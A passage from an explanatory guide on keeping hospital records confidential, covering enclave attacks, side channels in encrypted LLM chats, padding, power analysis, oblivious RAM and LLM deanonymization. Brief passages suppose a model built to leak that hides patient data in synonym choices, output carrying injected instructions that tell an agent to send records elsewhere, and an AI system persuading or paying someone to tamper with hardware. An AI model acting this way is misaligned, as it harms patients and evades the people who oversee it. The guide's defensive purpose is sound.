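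The board used in Battering RAM behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects some memory addresses so that the processor decrypts the enclave's data for the attacker or accepts old data as new. WireTap and TEE.fail only record the memory traffic. The processor uses a secret random number each time it signs a report, and the attacker works out that number by matching the ciphertexts that signing produces in memory against ciphertexts of known values. With an ordinary elliptic-curve signature, anyone who knows the random number can calculate the signing key.

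A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen record because its holder can run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a report that describes the program as an approved enclave. The report passes all the hospital's checks, so the hospital sends its records to the impostor. TEE.fail showed that forged reports could also make an unprotected Nvidia graphics chip pass for a protected one, which matters because most large models run on such chips.

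Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. An outsider would have to enter the data center and take control of the machine's operating system. But enclaves are mainly meant to keep data from the operator, whose staff can do both. A hospital that uses one still has to trust the operator's locks, cameras and hiring. It can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from machines that the provider has registered at a known site, so that a key stolen elsewhere is useless.

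Enclaves protect better against an AI system that gets into the operator's network, because it can't fit a circuit board by itself, though it could try to persuade or pay someone to do so. Enclaves can also be attacked through software, so owners have to install the chip makers' fixes.

### Hiding data from the operator and from the model

An enclave hides the records from the company but not from the company's model. Attestation identifies the weights the enclave has loaded by their digest, which doesn't show how the model will behave. If the software lets the model search the web, the model could include a diagnosis in a search query, and every signature would still be valid. The hospital should therefore insist on software that connects only to the hospital and erases everything after each request.

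Under homomorphic encryption, the plaintext never appears on the service's machines. The model computes on ciphertexts, so anything it infers about a patient, such as a diagnosis, exists there only in encrypted form. The diagnosis can't leak through a search query or a log, because nothing on the server can decrypt it. Multi-party computation gives the same protection as long as the servers don't pool their shares. Some people have also suggested running an untrusted AI system under homomorphic encryption, so that only the key-holder could read its output.

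The output still depends on the records, and the hospital will decrypt it. Suppose the hospital asks for a newsletter article based on encrypted records and publishes it. A model designed to leak could hide 40 bits in the article by choosing between two synonyms at 40 places. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one patient in a million, and the other 20 could encode the diagnosis. The decrypted output should stay as confidential as the records it came from. Passing it to an agent is also risky, because the text could contain instructions for the agent to send the records elsewhere.

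Companies have a reason to dislike this secrecy. If they can't read what users send, they can't detect that someone is using the service to plan a crime, unless they also run their safety filters under encryption or inside the enclave.

An enclave is the only one of the three tools that is fast enough today for drafting letters or summarizing records, and it suits a hospital that trusts the model and the company's physical security. A hospital that doesn't trust the model should remove names and other identifying details first, or use homomorphic encryption for the few jobs that need only a score. Multi-party computation fits best between two organizations that each have something to keep secret and can each run a server.

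### Revealing one result and nothing else

Homomorphic encryption gives the service an encrypted result that only the hospital can read. Sometimes the service needs to read the result too, for example to forward urgent messages first. Functional encryption provides a key that reveals one chosen function of the plaintext, such as whether a message is urgent, and hides everything else. Practical schemes handle only simple functions, such as weighted sums. The data owner also has to limit how many keys it gives out, because someone who learns 100 independent weighted sums of a record with 100 numbers can solve for every number.

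Program obfuscation would let the hospital hand over a program that anyone could run without being able to work out its contents, including a hidden decryption key. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build a strong form of it from assumptions that many cryptographers find plausible, although one of them involves elliptic curves and would fail against a quantum computer. The known constructions are far too slow to use. Even perfect obfuscation would let whoever holds the program run it on as many inputs as they liked, so obfuscating a password checker wouldn't protect a password that is easy to guess.

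## Checking what lengths, timing, replies and context reveal

A cipher doesn't hide how long a message is, when it is sent, how the receiver reacts to it, or how much power a computer uses while it handles the key. Cryptographers call these leaks side channels. An owner can look for them by playing the indistinguishability game with everything the adversary can observe, not just the ciphertext.

1. Using the threat model, list what the adversary can record from its position, such as packet sizes and times, error messages, power use, or the order in which programs read files.
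2. Choose two secrets of the same kind, such as a normal and an abnormal test result. Process each one many times and record everything on the list.
3. Train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on some of the recordings. Then test it on the others.
4. If it does better than chance, remove one kind of measurement at a time to find out which ones it relies on. Fix those leaks and test again.
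5. Separately, repeat the guessing test described earlier, in which a capable model sees only public facts.

Suppose the classifier sorts 560 of 1,000 new recordings correctly. Blind guessing would do that well only about once in 12,000 tries, so the recordings are leaking information, and the adversary's advantage is at least 0.12. A classifier that does no better than guessing is weaker evidence that nothing leaks, because a better classifier might succeed.

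### Recognizing the topic of an encrypted chat

A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally adds a constant number of bytes to each piece of data. If that overhead is 100 bytes, the answer "Money laundering is illegal" might travel as pieces of 105, 111, 103 and 108 bytes, counting the space before each word after the first. Someone who runs the local Wi-Fi network or works for the internet provider can't read the words but can see how long they are.

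In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to write sentences that fit such lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether packet sizes and intervals reveal the topic of a question even when a service sends several tokens together. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 questions about the legality of money laundering. They put each question to 28 models up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained a classifier to detect the topic, leaving out a fifth of the money-laundering questions so that they could test it on wording that was not in the training data.

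The attack's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. The researchers combined the two into one score, where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, usually from packet sizes alone. It scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

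The study considers an eavesdropper who watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the topic. It projects that the eavesdropper could catch at least a fifth of the conversations about the topic with 100% precision for 17 models, and half of them for eight of those models. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, warns that these figures are projections from limited data.

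At 50% recall, the published precision for several models is 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce. The 100% figures therefore probably mean that there were no false alarms among those questions. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 780, which would produce about 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations and a precision below 4%. So the study shows that the topic leaks strongly, but not that an eavesdropper could find conversations on that topic among many others without mistakes.

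The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some providers declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece of the response, and Microsoft copied it. The researchers tested three defenses on GPT-4o-mini, which was especially easy to attack.

| Defense | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
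|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more traffic |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used the attack. In *NetEcho*, however, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chat application and found full defenses in only one.

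Their attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records conversations together with their traffic. The attacker then finds recordings that resemble the victim's traffic and has a language model write a conversation that fits it. In medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of each conversation's information on average. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so a successful reconstruction could still get important details wrong. The attack works better when the subject is narrow, so a hospital's specialized chatbot is a better target than a general one.

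Timing alone can leak information. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a low-randomness setting, it was right 78% to 100% of the time across four speculative decoding methods. With more randomness, its accuracy against one method fell to 24%, still above the 2% expected from guessing.

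Groups of agents have recognizable patterns too. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working together on ten kinds of task, such as contract analysis and medical reasoning. Their classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time. Without any information about sizes, it was right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The test was easier than real surveillance, because the classifier knew all the possible tasks and when each job began and ended. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an observer can, over a longer period, infer a user's personal attributes from the agents they use.

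### What padding costs

Suppose the hospital sends each patient one of four encrypted letters. "All clear" is 200 bytes long and goes to 70% of patients. "Please repeat the test" is 300 bytes and goes to 15%, "See a specialist" is 500 bytes and goes to 10%, and "Come in today" is 1,000 bytes and goes to 5%. An observer who knows the four letters can identify each one by its length.

If the observer sees length i with probability p_i, the lengths reveal on average

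p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … bits

For these letters, the sum is 0.36 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.22 = 1.32 bits. If all four were equally likely, the sum would be 2 bits. The hospital can reduce the leak by padding the letters with meaningless bytes before encryption.

| Padding | Lengths the observer sees | Bits revealed on average | Average bytes per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 300, 500, 1,000 | 1.32 | 285 |
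| To the next power of two | 256, 512, 512, 1,024 | 1.08 | 358 |
| To one of two sizes | 300, 300, 1,000, 1,000 | 0.61 | 405 |
| All to the longest | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Padding every letter to the length of the longest multiplies the traffic by 3.5, but for 10,000 letters that adds only about 7 megabytes. It is the right choice here, especially because some patients are harmed more than the average suggests. With two sizes, anyone who sees a 1,000-byte letter learns that the chance it says "Come in today" is 33%, up from 5%.

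Padding everything to the length of the longest item adds too much data when sizes range from a short note to a film. For such collections, *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) proposes Padmé, a rule that rounds lengths up by at most 12%. Files of up to a gigabyte can then have only about 620 different sizes, so a file's size reveals at most 9.3 bits. Rounding up to 16-byte blocks would leave 67 million sizes, or 26 bits. But Padmé would pad the four letters to 208, 304, 512 and 1,024 bytes, so an observer could still tell them apart.

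The same paper leaves out random padding because an adversary can average it away. If the hospital adds 0 to 99 random bytes to each message, an adversary who averages 100 messages of the same kind can estimate their true length to within about 3 bytes. A chatbot's answer contains hundreds of tokens, which helps explain why the random fields weakened the Whisper Leak attack without stopping it.

*RFC 8446* (Rescorla, 2018) provides a place for padding in every TLS 1.3 record but leaves the amount to the programmer. *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (IETF, 2026) has since replaced it. *TLS1.3 record padding* (Jeliński, 2022) reports that Java's software added exactly 16 zeros to every record. This used bandwidth and hid nothing, since an observer could subtract 16. The manual for GnuTLS, a TLS library, also warns that the time a program takes to process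 a message can reveal its length despite the padding.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes Tamaraw, a defense for web browsing that sends padded data at a fixed rate. This hides timing and provably limits an attacker's accuracy. Another defense, Walkie-Talkie, groups packets into bursts and makes pairs of websites look alike. It adds about 31% to the traffic and 34% to the delay.

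For a chatbot, the hospital could turn off streaming and have the service send every answer after 20 seconds in one 8-kilobyte block. An observer would then learn only that someone had asked a question, if the question was padded too and every answer fitted the block. Even a one-word answer would take 20 seconds to arrive. A virtual private network (VPN), which Microsoft recommends as an extra layer, hides from the local network which service the hospital uses. It doesn't remove the patterns in length and timing, and the VPN's operator can observe them. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) finds that packet lengths and intervals can distinguish different browsing styles as well as different websites.

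### Learning from rejected messages

An adversary that can send messages to the receiver may learn from the replies. Suppose the hospital's server receives appointment days encrypted with a one-time pad modulo 100. Day 17 with the pad 60 gives the ciphertext 77. The server reports an error for any day above 31 and wrongly accepts changed versions of the same message.

An adversary that has intercepted the ciphertext 77 submits 78, 79 and so on. The server accepts each one until 92, which it rejects because it decrypts to 32, an invalid day. The adversary has added 15, so the original day was 32 − 15 = 17. It could have found the answer in five submissions by halving the range of possible days each time. The pad is perfectly secret against someone who only listens, but each reply reveals up to one bit about the plaintext.

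In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers' error messages allowed a similar attack on RSA. Decrypting one message took about a million altered ciphertexts, which an AI agent could easily send by writing a script. Complaints can help a dishonest service find a homomorphic key in the same way. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* describes another version, in which someone who can read a shared file finds out who else can by altering it and watching whose decryption fails.

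The remedy is encryption that is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. With symmetric encryption, the sender adds a tag, as with the one-time pad, and the receiver checks it before looking at the content. The receiver therefore rejects every altered message, so an attacker learns nothing new from the rejections. Public-key schemes usually rely on the re-encryption check that KINDI's designers left out. When that check fails, ML-KEM returns an unrelated key that looks random instead of reporting an error.

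The program must also reject every bad message in the same way. If it reports "wrong tag" for some and "wrong format" for others, or takes longer to reject some than others, the adversary can tell how far a message got through the checks. Rescorla's standard forbids an old TLS alert that reported failed decryption separately. The hospital can test its own server by submitting thousands of ciphertexts, each altered in a different place, and comparing the content, length and timing of the replies.

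### Reading keys from power use

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, which lets an adversary attack a key in small pieces. AES begins by combining each of the 16 bytes of a 128-bit key with one byte of the message. An adversary that can infer each result from the power use has to consider only 256 possibilities per key byte, or 4,096 in all, instead of 2^128.

Neural networks are good at finding faint patterns in a chip's power use. The attacker buys the same kind of chip as the victim's, runs it with known keys and records its power use during each encryption. Each recording is called a trace, and the attacker trains a network to estimate the value of a byte from it. The attacker then applies the network to traces from the victim's chip. A trace contains a pattern to learn, unlike a ciphertext, because the physical signal depends on the key.

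Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, review several results of this kind. One attack recovered a key from a protected version of AES with a single trace, where they say older statistical methods would need millions. Another carried over from one device to others with more than 99.9% accuracy. A third picked up the chip's radio emissions from 25 meters away, though only in a laboratory. The review also cites a single-trace attack on key generation in Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM. (Its claim that language models fail completely at attacking the ciphers themselves is out of date.)

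The main defense is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares inside the chip, much as multi-party computation does among servers. The chip picks new shares for every run, so an attacker has to measure all of them in the same run and combine the results. With enough noise, each extra share roughly multiplies the number of traces needed. If one share would take 100 traces, two would take about 10,000 and three about a million.

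In practice, masking often protects less than this. ML-KEM multiplies large polynomials using 128 small multiplications, and *The Price of Peeking* (2026) explains that each one handles secret values in a short, easily located sequence of instructions. Researchers have targeted this step even in a masked version, where the chip processed the shares one after the other. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) cites an attack on a six-share version of Kyber in which neural networks recovered individual message bits with more than 99% success. If the signal is clear enough, a network can read all the shares in one run and add them up.

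Masking also makes a chip slower, so designers combine it with noise, shuffled operations and limits on how often someone can use the key. A laboratory can test the chip by recording one set of traces with a fixed secret and another with random secrets. If the two sets differ statistically, the chip leaks, though not necessarily enough to reveal the key.

Most of these attacks require a probe near the device, so they matter for staff cards, medical implants and other devices that a thief could steal. A language model in a distant data center can't attach a probe, although it could analyze traces that a person recorded. Software can sometimes replace the probe. In 2020 researchers extracted AES keys from Intel processors using power readings that any program on the machine could request, and Intel then restricted access to those readings. An agent is therefore more dangerous if it runs code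 on the computer that holds the key.

### Which records someone opens

When the hospital stores encrypted records with a cloud company, the company can't read them, but it can see the access pattern, meaning which records the hospital opens and when. If someone opens one record every three weeks, just before the chemotherapy clinic, the company can guess the diagnosis.

Downloading the whole collection every time would hide the access pattern completely, but with a million records of 10 kilobytes each, reading one record would mean downloading 10 gigabytes. Oblivious RAM, which Oded Goldreich introduced in 1987, hides the pattern with much less traffic. A later version called Path ORAM works as follows.

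1. The company stores the records in a tree of small containers. Each container holds four encrypted items, some of them dummies. The hospital assigns each record to a random branch and keeps the list of branches itself.
2. To read a record, the hospital downloads every container from the root of the tree to the end of the record's branch.
3. It assigns the record to a new random branch.
4. It encrypts everything again with fresh randomness and writes containers back along the same path. A record that doesn't fit stays on the hospital's computer for the time being.

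The company sees only a series of random branches. If the hospital reads the same record twice, the second branch is unrelated to the first. With a million records, the tree has about 21 levels, and each read downloads 84 items and uploads 84. Reading 10 kilobytes therefore means transferring 168 items, or about 1.7 megabytes. Researchers have proved that for this kind of storage, the extra data transferred must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of records, so no future version can make it negligible for a large collection.

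Oblivious RAM doesn't hide how often or when the hospital reads data. The hospital can hide both by making a fixed number of reads every hour, most of them dummies. For a small collection, keeping a full copy on the hospital's own computers is simpler.

### Facts that a model can infer without the ciphertext

Suppose a patient's record is perfectly encrypted, but the patient writes online about losing her hair, shopping for a wig and taking every third Tuesday off work. A model can infer from these posts that she is probably having chemotherapy, without using the encrypted record.

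Language models are good at such inferences. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model now long out of date, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a writer who hadn't named their city mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual driving maneuver that points to Melbourne.

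Models can also identify anonymous authors. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

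In a larger test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, their method found 45.1% of them, while an older method without language models found 0.1%. A larger pool of accounts gave little protection. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000.

Recall would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, since everyone in these two tests had once linked their accounts publicly. The precision figures also apply only when the right person is among the candidates. In a harder test, the researchers used interviews with scientists whose transcripts the publisher had already redacted. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't fully verify them.

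The more someone writes, the easier it is to link their posts, and the effect is large. The researchers split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% for those with ten or more films in common.

The same problem affects a hospital that removes names from records before sending them to a model. The paper cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and sex single out 87% of people in the United States. The hospital should also replace birth dates with age ranges and remove unusual details, unless the model needs them. It can then test the result by asking another model, running on the hospital's own computers, to identify the patients.

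The owner can tell a leak from an inference by comparing a model's guess from public facts alone with its guess from public facts and the recorded traffic. If public facts give a 5% chance that a patient received the "Come in today" letter and the letter's length raises it to 100%, padding can bring it back down to 5%. If public facts alone give 90%, padding, masking and oblivious RAM can't lower the chance any further, because the adversary can reach that figure without the information these methods hide.

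The owner can then change only what is public. A patient can post less, wait until the treatment is over, or use separate accounts that never mention the same details. Deleting old posts helps against a model that later searches the web, but not against one already trained on them or an adversary that kept a copy.
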